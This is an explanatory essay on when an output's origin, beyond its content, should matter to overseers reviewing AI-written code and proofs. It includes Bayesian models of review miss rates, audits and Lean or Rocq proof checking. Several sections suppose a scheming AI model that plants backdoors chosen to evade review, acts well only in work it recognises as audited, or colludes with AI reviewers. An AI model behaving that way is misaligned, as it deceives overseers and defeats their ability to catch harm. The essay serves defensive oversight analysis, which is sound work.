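# When the origin of an output should matter to an overseer, beyond its content

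## What a clean review shows, and what the source adds

People who run software projects, journals, standards bodies and AI companies often decide whether to accept work they did not produce. They can examine the work itself by reading the code, following the proof or running the tests. They can also examine its history, meaning who or what produced it, at whose request, and how it reached them. Security engineers and philosophers have long disagreed about how much the history should count once the work looks sound. The disagreement matters more now that AI models write code, proofs and training data, because a model might have aims that its developers do not share and might be skilled enough to hide them.

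A reviewer checks two identical short functions that decide which users may open a file. One comes from a colleague of fifteen years, and the other from an AI model that may be scheming, which means pursuing aims its developers do not share and hiding this from them. The reviewer reads both with the same care, runs the same tests and finds nothing wrong. Should the clean review settle both cases?

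An *output* is anything someone submits for acceptance, such as code, a proof, a dataset, a constant or a trained model. Its *source* is the person, group or AI model that produced it. Its *origin*, or provenance, includes the source, the request and process behind the output, and the route by which it arrived. The *overseer* decides whether to accept the output, and the *reviewer*, human or AI, inspects it. In *content-only review*, the overseer relies on inspection and tests and gives origin no weight. In *provenance-aware oversight*, origin can change how much checking an output gets, who does the checking, or whether the overseer accepts it at all. Most flaws are ordinary mistakes. A *planted defect* is a flaw that someone put in on purpose, and a *backdoor* is a planted defect that stays inactive until a condition its maker chose is met.

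Two sources can produce identical code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) recalled that he and Dennis Ritchie, with whom he built Unix, once unknowingly wrote the same 20-line program, character for character. But the example of a colleague and a model writing identical code can mislead, because an overseer who holds both copies and sees that they match has no good reason to trust one more than the other. Both will do the same thing when run. The colleague's copy is even some evidence that the model's is safe, since an honest person solving the same problem wrote the same code. Overseers usually have only one copy, from one source, and a clean review of it.

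Thompson put a program's origin ahead of its inspection. In his subtitle, he asked how far anyone should trust a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses, his term for flaws that are deliberate rather than accidental, and suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and added that no amount of scrutiny of a program's text would make up for not having created it. Taken literally, this advice is useless to nearly everyone, since nobody writes all the code they run, but it is the extreme position in favor of judging code by its origin.

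### Screening off

Yudkowsky (2007) defends the opposite position in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a man called Arthur who hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes. Neither gives reasons, and Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. Arthur then hears two claims about physics. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie's argument needs several leaps of faith. Arthur again assigns 90% to David's claim and 10% to Ernie's.

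The two pairs differ once Arthur learns the missing information about each. If Barry and Charles both produce full technical cases, equally good, and the references check out, Barry's lead shrinks to little or nothing. If David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials (both physicists, or both clowns), David's lead stays the same. The asymmetry is that someone who knows the speaker's authority still wants to hear the argument, but someone who knows the argument fully has "very little left to learn from authority".

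Probability theorists have a name for this pattern, *screening off*, and Yudkowsky explains it with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler:

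P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

Truth, argument and expert opinion form the same kind of causal chain. A claim's truth leads to good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade experts, so a listener who has the whole argument learns nothing more from an expert's agreement.

An output's content screens off its source when someone who fully knows the content would learn nothing more from knowing the source. This seems to fit code even better than geology. A program's text determines what it does in a given environment, and the author's intentions can affect its behavior only through that text. An overseer who knew what the program would do on every possible input would not need to know who wrote it.

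"Fully" is a demanding condition, because Arthur must know enough to follow the technical case, and the case must contain everything that went into the speaker's belief. Even then, Yudkowsky concedes, some reliance on authority remains, because a better expert is more likely to know of counterevidence and because judging a single step can take decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that such full cases, presented to people who can follow them, exist only in a few technical fields, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky granted this and fell back on a rule of thumb that people should lean against deferring when they can partly judge the argument, since they tend to defer too much in those cases. A commenter disputed this rule too in 2024, arguing that one flaw can ruin an argument and that someone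 who evaluates only part of it may never reach the flaw.

That last objection fits code review closely. After reading the text for an hour and running some tests, the reviewer gives the overseer a verdict of "passed", not complete knowledge of what the function does. The overseer is like someone who cannot see the sprinkler and has only the word of a neighbour who glanced over the fence and thought it was off. It would be strange for that person to ignore whether it is night. Complete knowledge of the content would screen off the source, but the overseer usually has only a report about the content. The source stops mattering only where that report is nearly as good as the content itself, as when a small program checks every step of a formal proof.

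### How source and content combine

A listener who has only a report needs a rule for weighing the reporter. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, derive one from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Their model contains a hypothesis that is true or false, a source that is reliable or unreliable, and a report whose probability depends on both. The chance of hearing the report if the hypothesis is true is then

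P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

and a matching line covers the case where the hypothesis is false. Reliability enters by multiplication. A doubtful source therefore does more than knock a fixed amount off an argument: it puts a ceiling on what any argument from that source can achieve.

Doubt about a source can tightly limit how far one report should move a listener, even when the evidence is perfect. Suppose the source has a 60% chance of being reliable, the value Hahn and colleagues use in their own illustration, and an unreliable source makes the report half the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. With perfect evidence, a reliable source makes the report if the hypothesis is true and never otherwise. The report then has probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. A listener who began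 at 50% ends at 80%, the most one report from this source can support.

Hahn and colleagues then tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which, for example, someone calls a drug safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects, and says he read this in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students gave higher ratings to the better source and to the larger number of experiments, and the two together raised ratings by more than their separate effects would predict. In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates read a strong, a weak or a very weak case for an energy drink, from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made a significant difference only to the weak case. The strong case, which was full of test results, changed the students' opinions by about the same amount whichever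 source it came from, roughly as screening off would predict.

This is consistent with Yudkowsky. The student who reads about fifty experiments cannot inspect them. She has only a statement that they took place, and how reliable that statement is depends on who makes it.

The drug argument has the same form as the argument from a clean review. Both conclude that there is no problem because nobody has found one. Logic books call this the argument from ignorance and list it among the fallacies, usually with the example that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they do not. Hahn and colleagues compare that example with the reasonable claim that a drug is safe because the *Lancet* has reported fifty studies without side effects. The strength of such an argument depends on how many chances the contrary evidence had to turn up, and how likely it was to turn up if it existed. For a clean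 review, the strength depends above all on the *miss rate*, the share of defective outputs that a review passes.

### When an appeal to the source is a fallacy

Older writers on logic treated most appeals to the source as errors, whether they attacked the speaker or deferred to an authority. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, observe that even scholars in this tradition increasingly accept some of these appeals as reasonable. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, offers a workable way to tell good appeals from bad ones by separating verification from testimony. The source adds nothing when the judge can verify the claim directly, as with a proof or a transparent demonstration, but when she has to rely on testimony, the speaker's expertise, incentives and what the speaker stands to lose are evidence.

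People do commit the fallacy. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 adults in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. Different groups saw identical comments under different labels. The label should have made no difference, because readers could judge the logic from what was on the screen. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when the label named a human author, 2.53 when it named an AI and 2.40 when there was no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Participants who believed a human had written the comments, alone or with AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner than the rest, apparently because they relied on the label in place of some of the reading.

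The three language models in the same study gave nearly the same ratings whatever the label, but that result does not hold everywhere. Loi reports a preregistered test with 2,976 ratings from five chat systems and one evaluator. One of the systems, GPT-6 Sol, gave a national-security argument a mean strength of 0.359 under the letterhead of the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 under that of College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the means were 0.742 for CODEPINK and 0.721 for College Republicans. A fixed preference for one group would have produced the same gap both times. Loi objects that, in the written evaluations he examined, doubt about whether the group would really have made the argument affected the score for the argument's strength. He does not object to models considering the source.

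An overseer relies on both verification and testimony. She has the function in front of her, but she takes the reviewer's verdict largely on trust, and the reviewer has examined only some of what the function can do. The function's source is evidence when it bears on what the review left open, so she can reasonably ask for a second look after an ordinary review because a model wrote the function. Appealing to the source is a fallacy when she uses it to override something she has established. She would be making this mistake, as Nahar's participants did, if she rejected a function for being written by a model after showing that it was correct on every input.

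Under some conditions, the source alone should settle the matter. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020), a paper on decision theory, states them as a lemma about two characters, Emma and Omega. If Emma believes that Omega reasons honestly by Bayes' theorem, started from the same prior beliefs as she did, and has all of her data and perhaps more, she should adopt whatever probability Omega announces. The long-known colleague comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for code that she wrote herself. The suspect model may know more about its own code than any reviewer does, including whether it planted something there, but that knowledge doesn't help the overseer because the model's honesty is in doubt.

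### The probability that a passed output is defective

Three quantities are enough to put the argument into figures. Let d be the share of a source's outputs that are defective, m the miss rate for that source's defects, and f the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. An output is defective and passes with probability dm. It is sound and passes with probability (1 − d)(1 − f). Dividing the defective passes by all passes gives

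P(defect | passed, source) = dm / (dm + (1 − d)(1 − f))

Suppose 5% of a source's functions contain a mistake, and the reviewer misses 20% of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound functions. These figures are invented. Of 1,000 functions, 50 contain a mistake, and 10 of those pass review. Of the 950 sound functions, 855 pass. An accepted function therefore has a 10 in 865 chance of containing a mistake, or about 1.2%.

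The same formula, written in odds, isolates the review's effect. A pass multiplies the odds of a defect by m / (1 − f), here 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. If m is zero, the odds fall to zero for any d below 1, and the source no longer affects the result. If m equals 1 − f, the reviewer passes bad outputs as often as good ones, and the overseer is left with only what she already knew about the source. Nearly all real reviews fall between these two cases.

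Both d and m can differ between sources, but an overseer who reviews only content in effect uses the same values for all of them.

### Four ways for the source to matter

The simplest difference a source can make is a higher d. Some authors make more mistakes than others, and more of those mistakes remain after an imperfect review. With the other figures unchanged, a source with d at 20% leaves a 5.3% chance of a defect after a pass, against 1.2% in the earlier example. This doesn't make "written by AI" a useful warning. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) counted 429,247 defects in its human-written Python, more than in the code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek-Coder and fewer than in the code from Qwen-Coder. Excluding one group of rule violations lowered the human total to about 227,000, close to ChatGPT's. The ranking therefore depends on the model and on what counts as a defect. The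 kinds of defect also differed between human and AI authors. The evidence on security in particular is thin. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a review of the field, finds that direct comparisons of human and AI code remain narrow. For ordinary mistakes, an overseer has better reason to look at a particular model's record than at whether the author was an AI.

A source can also raise m, the miss rate, which depends on what the reviewer is looking for as well as on who she is. In an experiment with 150 developers, *Less is More* (2022) found that instructions to attend to security significantly affected whether reviewers detected vulnerabilities. Automated tools also miss some kinds of weakness. *SecDrift* (2026) used a scanner to look for security weaknesses in AI-written programs, and in six categories of weakness the scanner flagged nothing. Two human reviewers then went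 through 90 programs from those categories and found vulnerable code that the scanner had missed, especially in cryptography and in the handling of text for web pages. The reviewers disagreed about 15 of the 90, mostly where the line between secure and insecure was a matter of judgement.

Nobody in either of those studies was trying to get a defect past the reviewer. A source that is trying will choose a defect the reviewer is likely to miss. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* compares a curious inquirer, who studies the signs on some closed boxes and then writes down which one probably holds a diamond, with a clever arguer hired by one of the boxes' owners. Even if both write the same words, only the inquirer's are evidence about the diamond, because they depend on the signs, while the arguer's depend only on which owner paid more. In a companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the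 arguer may make only true statements but can choose which ones to make. A buyer who can examine the box herself can add up all the signs and ignore him, but one who can't has to ask why he chose those facts. A reviewer reading a scheming model's code is partly in the second buyer's position, because even if every line she checks is correct, the model influenced which lines she was likely to check.

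In the theory of testimony, Collins and colleagues draw a related distinction between two models of an unreliable witness. In one, the witness's statements are as good as random, so the listener learns nothing from them. In the other, the witness can be "anti-reliable", meaning that what he asserts is evidence for the opposite. A careless programmer is more like the first witness, because his mistakes fall anywhere, including where reviewers look. A schemer places defects deliberately, with the review in mind.

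The formula gives a probability, but the overseer also cares about how much harm the defect would do if it is real. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, borrows Anderson and Roger Needham's phrase "programming Satan's computer". On what Schneier calls Murphy's computer, things go wrong at random, and engineers know a good deal about handling that. On Satan's computer, an intelligent adversary works to make things "fail in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". Many ordinary bugs do little damage because they cause a visible error and someone fixes them, but a planted defect is likely to do whatever damage the planter wanted.

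Finally, defects may not be independent. A defect that a model planted is strong evidence about the rest of its work, unlike a single slip by a programmer. People similarly use individual claims to judge a speaker's reliability. In the experiments of Collins and colleagues, hearing an unexpected claim lowered the speaker's perceived reliability by 1.12 points on an eleven-point scale, and hearing an expected one raised it by 0.45. A replication confirmed the rise but was inconclusive about the fall. The rise is more worrying for an overseer, because a source with hidden aims can earn trust by submitting a long run of unremarkable work.

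The reviewer may also not be independent of the author. An AI reviewer may share the author's blind spots, or it may *collude*, which means knowingly passing a defect that another model, or another copy of itself, has planted. An overseer may therefore want a *trusted reviewer*, one she relies on because of what she knows about it, such as a model she judges too weak to scheme.

### A rare defect with a large cost

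An invented example combines these considerations. The values for ordinary mistakes stay the same, with d at 5%, m at 20% and f at 10%. There is also a 10% chance that the model is scheming. If it is, it plants a defect in 2% of its outputs, and the reviewer misses 80% of these defects because the model chooses them to evade review. An ordinary defect does 1 unit of harm and a planted one does 1,000.

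| | Ordinary defect | Planted defect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before review | 5% | 0.2% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 80% |
| Chance after a pass | about 1.2% | about 0.19% |
| Cost if present | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss per accepted output | about 0.012 | about 1.85 |

An accepted output is about six times as likely to contain an ordinary mistake as a planted defect, yet planted defects account for more than 99% of the expected loss. The review cut the rate of ordinary mistakes from 5% to 1.2%, but the rate of planted defects only from 0.2% to 0.185%. Repeating the same kind of review would do little about planted defects, because their source has already allowed for it. A second review, even a fully independent one, would lower the rate of mistakes to about 0.26% and the rate of planted defects only to about 0.17%.

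This result depends a good deal on the choice of numbers. The most arbitrary is the harm of a planted defect, set at 1,000 times that of an ordinary mistake, but planted defects would still account for the larger loss at any multiple above about six. With the multiple left at 1,000, the chance of scheming could drop from 10% to about one in 1,600 before the two losses were equal. The weakest input is probably the 2%, since nobody knows how often a scheming model would act.

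If, after fifteen years, the overseer in the example puts the chance that the colleague would plant anything at one in 10,000 and leaves every other figure unchanged, the expected loss from planted defects is about 0.002, well below the 0.012 from honest mistakes. The clean review is then enough for her code, or at least leaves the overseer with only the ordinary worry about mistakes. It is not enough for the model's identical code arriving on its own, even though the reviewer saw the same text and made no error in either case.

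The averages in the table don't show the dependence between outputs. The example predicts an average of 1.85 planted defects among 1,000 accepted outputs, but almost no batch would contain close to that number. There is about a 90% chance that the model is honest and the batch contains none, and about a 10% chance that the model is scheming and the batch contains around 18 or 19. If the overseer confirms a single planted defect, the chance of one in each of the other outputs rises about tenfold, to 1.85%, even though their content is unchanged.

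### What a track record is worth

The 10% suspicion need not stay at 10%. An overseer can audit some of the model's work far more thoroughly than she could afford to review all of it, and a run of clean audits should count in the model's favour. Suppose a thorough audit catches 80% of planted defects and raises no false alarms. A scheming model plants a defect in 2% of outputs, so each audit has a 1.6% chance of exposing it. The chance that it survives 100 audits is 0.984 to the hundredth power, or about 20%. An honest model survives them all. By Bayes' theorem the suspicion falls to

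(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

That is real progress, though perhaps less than one might expect from a hundred clean audits. The expected loss from planted defects is now about 0.4 per accepted output, still some 35 times the loss from ordinary mistakes. Getting the suspicion down to 1% would take about 149 clean audits. A record of ordinary reviews is much weaker evidence, because they catch only 20% of planted defects. If 100 of them find nothing planted, the suspicion falls only to 6.9%. If the model planted a defect in only one output in a thousand, 100 clean, thorough audits would leave the suspicion at about 9.3%, because there would be fewer defects to find.

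This assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not its work will be audited. If it can tell which work will be audited and plants defects only in the rest, it passes every audit just as an honest model would, so the suspicion stays at 10% no matter how many audits there are.

Some evidence exists on how well models can make such distinctions, though it concerns safety tests more than code audits. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified test settings 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An overseer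 who watched only for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

Looking inside the model does not yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, using three families of methods built on the original model, before this training, so that the methods contained no information about what the symbol meant. None predicted it reliably, even though the setting was easy because the model was responding to conspicuous cues.

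It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from expressing the thought that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to elicit them. The paper also cites other researchers who added or removed such thoughts in the reasoning of several openly available models and found small effects at most.

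To get a sense of scale, suppose that the 45.5% applies to the invented example, so that a scheming model recognises that share of audits and holds back in them. A hundred clean audits would then lower the suspicion from 10% to about 4.4%, rather than to the 2.2% given by the simple calculation. The overseer has some control over how many audits the model recognises. If she picks work to audit at random from what the model has already finished for real users, the model cannot tell while writing which work will be audited. If she sets special test tasks, the model may notice that they differ from real work, and she may not be able to see the difference herself.

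## Machine-checked proofs: when the source stops mattering

An audit covers only a sample of a model's work, but a formal proof can establish one precisely stated property of a program for every input it could receive. A second program can check every step of the proof. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how someone could use such proofs to run code from strangers.

### Proof-carrying code

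An early application was the packet filter, a small program that examines each packet of data arriving from a network and either passes it on or rejects it. Filters run fastest inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious one could crash the machine or read other users' data. Necula's procedure has four steps.

1. The owner of the machine publishes a safety policy. It lists what a filter may do, such as read the packet and write to a small scratch area, and what the filter may take for granted when it starts.
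2. The producer writes the filter and applies a fixed procedure that turns the code and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula, by any method at all, and sends the code and the proof together.
4. The owner applies the same procedure to the code that arrived, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes the resulting formula. The filter can then run at full speed with nothing watching it.

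Suppose the policy guarantees that every packet is at least 64 bytes long. A filter that reads the byte at position 12 must meet the condition that 12 is less than n for every packet length n of at least 64, which is easy to prove. A filter that reads position 100 needs 100 to be less than n for the same lengths. That is false, so nobody can supply a proof. If the producer adds a test that skips short packets, the condition applies only to lengths above 100 and can be proved.

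The owner doesn't need to trust the producer, because she derives the formula herself from the code she received. She doesn't need to trust the delivery route either. If someone alters the filter in transit, either the proof no longer fits and she rejects the filter, or the proof still fits and the altered filter also obeys the policy. She has to examine the checker and the formula-building procedure once, and can then use them for every producer. If both are correct, the miss rate for violations of the policy is zero, whatever the filter's source.

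In Necula's scheme, the proof shows the owner that the code is safe in the ways she listed, but not that it is useful. A filter that discards every packet would satisfy her policy. She wrote the list herself and suffers if it is too short, whereas many AI-written proofs cover a list written by someone other than the person relying on them.

### The same arrangement in mathematics

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks each finished proof against the rules of logic. In an example from Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, proving that 3 is odd requires supplying a whole number k with 3 = 2k + 1. If the author supplies 2, Lean rejects the proof because the equation is false. Real proofs use elaborate automation to find such steps, but de Moura says users need to trust only the kernel,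 not him or the automation. Several independent kernels exist, and anyone can write another.

Nobody has to trust an AI model that writes proofs, just as nobody has to trust other proof automation. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore argued that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" when they write proofs, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again. He would choose AI-generated code over handwritten code if the model could prove it correct.

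The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work a proof checker saves. After a large prize was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year. A reader would have been sensible to start with the authors who had some standing, but standing did not guarantee a correct proof. Andrew Wiles presented his in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a complete Lean proof in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. No referee has to read its 13 million lines, because Lean accepted the proof, which rests on Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

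That comparison matters as much as the kernel's check. Claude introduced many definitions along the way, and a bad one could have given an intermediate theorem a silly meaning. It could not affect what the conclusion means, because the conclusion is about whole numbers and their powers, which other people had already defined. To know what Lean has checked, a reader must read the final statement and every definition it uses, which for Fermat's Last Theorem is a few lines.

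### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Longer statements are harder to vouch for. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant c above zero, every method of solving the puzzle takes at least 2^(cn) steps.

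Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explained the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, if slowly, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c one cares to choose. Fortnow adds in parentheses that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. The weaker bound still sinks the hypothesis. But someone who quoted the paper's figure and called it machine-checked would be wrong, and nothing in Lean would have warned them.

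Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but two days after the release he thought it "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". Besides the Lean file, he had Anthropic's own paper to go on, as well as simpler proofs posted by two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali.

OpenAI also brought in outside experts. According to Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Ryan Williams of MIT led the work of understanding and verifying the result, and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before publication. A formal refutation has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps, and experts like these are well placed to judge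 whether the definitions are the usual ones.

OpenAI's other large result of that autumn, a proof announced in September that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, came with an open dispute about its origin. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumors among mathematicians about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. The proof's origin matters a good deal for credit but has no bearing on whether the argument is valid. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result while the controversy went on. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that nobody needs to take the company's word when anyone can rerun the check. It also found that the published claim was narrower than the one in the announcement.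 The Lean check did not cover the announcement, so readers had only OpenAI's word for the broader claim.

### What a proof about a software library covers

Mathematicians mostly agree on what their statements should say, but programmers seldom have a full specification of what their software should do, so a proof about software usually covers only one part of it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. It built on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by *fuzzing*, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. The verification project turned 239 of these entry points into formal statements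 that the library does not crash on any input up to a certain size, rather than only on the inputs tested. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction.

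EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the proofs hold. One of the proofs establishes, roughly, that for any input under 64 MB through its entry point, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. This applies to the program compiled for a RISC-V processor and running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and it assumes that the processor and Linux behave as the project's models of them do.

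That result is far stronger than anything fuzzing could establish. It doesn't cover a 70 MB file, parts of the library that the entry point never reaches, errors that arise only when two threads interfere with each other, or the same library compiled for the Intel or Arm chips in most laptops and phones. The largest gap is that it doesn't rule out wrong answers. An image decoder that returns the wrong picture exits normally, as does a routine that accepts a forged signature, and someone planting a defect would probably prefer such an error to a crash.

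An overseer can therefore stop asking who wrote the library when she is worried about a memory error in that particular build, but her other worries are unaffected. For example, Claude also patched bugs that it found during the project. The proof of the patched library shows that the code does not crash under the stated conditions. Checking whether a patch changed what the library computes still takes ordinary review, where it matters who wrote the patch.

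The statements to be proved came from fuzz tests that people had written earlier for another purpose, which was better than letting the model that wrote the proofs decide what was worth proving. Anthropic is publishing components that the proofs assume are correct, and has invited others to check the work.

### Who wrote the statement

No checker can compare a formal statement with what somebody had in mind. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labor went into statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. A theorem of a few lines is easy to read, but a complete cryptographic protocol can take a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found reading them much easier than checking the original paper's arguments by hand. To speed up the review, it had Claude mock up a document with the Lean source on one side and English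 versions of the theorems on the other. This is a sensible aid, but a tired reader will drift toward the English and end up relying on whoever wrote it.

Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal is much larger. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the app's security protocol, resting on about 26,000 lines that the reader must trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. An AI agent drafts the specifications under human guidance, other agents write proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. Only about one line in 250 therefore needs a trustworthy origin, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully, and the people reading them can miss errors, like any other reviewers.

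Experts get specifications wrong even when no hostile model is involved. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verification company Cryspen, examined Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The specification computed a different function from the one in the official US standard. Cryspen's chief research scientist had introduced the error in the first version, in August 2024. Proofs against that specification would have shown only that the code matched the wrong function. But the developers had told the checker to accept the relevant module without proof, so the checker never exposed the mismatch between code and specification. The project's status file still marked the module "yes" in every category.

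Here the code and the specification disagreed, so a finished proof attempt would have exposed the problem. But if one author writes both, and both depart from the standard in the same way, the proof succeeds. An honest author would do this only by carrying the same misunderstanding into both, while a scheming author could do it deliberately.

The label that people attach to a proof can go wrong as well. The Ethereum Foundation, reviewing proofs about a system called SP1, observed that its developers had claimed "correctness" where they had verified only the "soundness" of certain instructions, a narrower property. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would like people to stop calling software formally verified at all, and to say which properties of it they have verified. He explains why the loose phrase used to do little harm. When people heard that researchers had verified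 the compiler CompCert or the operating-system kernel seL4, they assumed that the proved properties were not trivial, because the work was so hard and the researchers' reputations depended on it. (He adds that other experts had also reviewed both systems and built on them, and that they had bugs all the same.)

The origin of a machine-checked proof was informative, even though the field prided itself on not needing it. The kernel checked that the proof was valid, but the researcher's name was evidence that the statement was meaningful, since someone was unlikely to spend ten years of their career proving a meaningless one. A proof that took an afternoon of computing gives no such evidence, and Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold.

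He also contrasts proofs with bug reports. A bug report identifies an input that makes the program fail, and anyone can check it by running that input. A proof of correctness is meant to show that no input makes the program fail, and a mistake in any of the trusted parts can invalidate it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a Claude model translate a software package into Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, whoever found them. But Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run does not show the package to be correct, since the proofs are about the model's own translation of the code and its own account of what the code should do.

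### What still has to come from somewhere trustworthy

Axioms are the easiest item to overlook. Lean allows an author to add new ones, and the kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from them, not that they are true. Mintpath advertises *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP. Its description mentions two added axioms, which the author calls classical results with published proofs. P versus NP remains open, and the claim depends entirely on those two axioms and on the definitions. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists another project on the same question whose developers formally refuted a set of their own assumptions. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the theorems that depended on these were valid but worthless.

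The checker and the software around it can also fail. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reported a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof appear to pass. The bug was outside the kernel and has since been patched. Fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the ordinary code on which the verified program runs (kirancodes.me). Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* lists similar layers under the company's own products, including system libraries, the compiler and the verification tools, and says that they need careful review and testing. Proving things about the compiled program, as the projects on OSS-Fuzz and Signal did, removes the need to trust the compiler but requires trusting a model of the processor.

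So Kleppmann's claim holds for the proof itself, but for very little else that comes with it. An overseer who receives code and a proof from a suspect model must get five other things from a more trustworthy source.

| What she relies on | What a careless or hostile supplier could do | How she can avoid relying on the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The statement and its definitions | State less than readers believe | Write it herself, or take it from a shared library |
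| The axioms and assumptions | Assume something false | Have the checker list the axioms, and judge each one |
| The model of the processor and operating system | Describe a machine unlike the real one | Reuse a public model that others have tested against hardware |
| The checker and the computer it runs on | Accept an invalid proof | Run a second, independently written kernel on her own machine |
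| The match between the proof and the program | Prove one program and ship another | Derive the formula from the code that arrived, as Necula's owner does |

Most of this work needs to be done only once. A good kernel or processor model can be reused for every later output, whatever its source, and thousands of other users have an interest in finding its faults. But each new piece of software needs its own statement, and for most software no shared library contains it.

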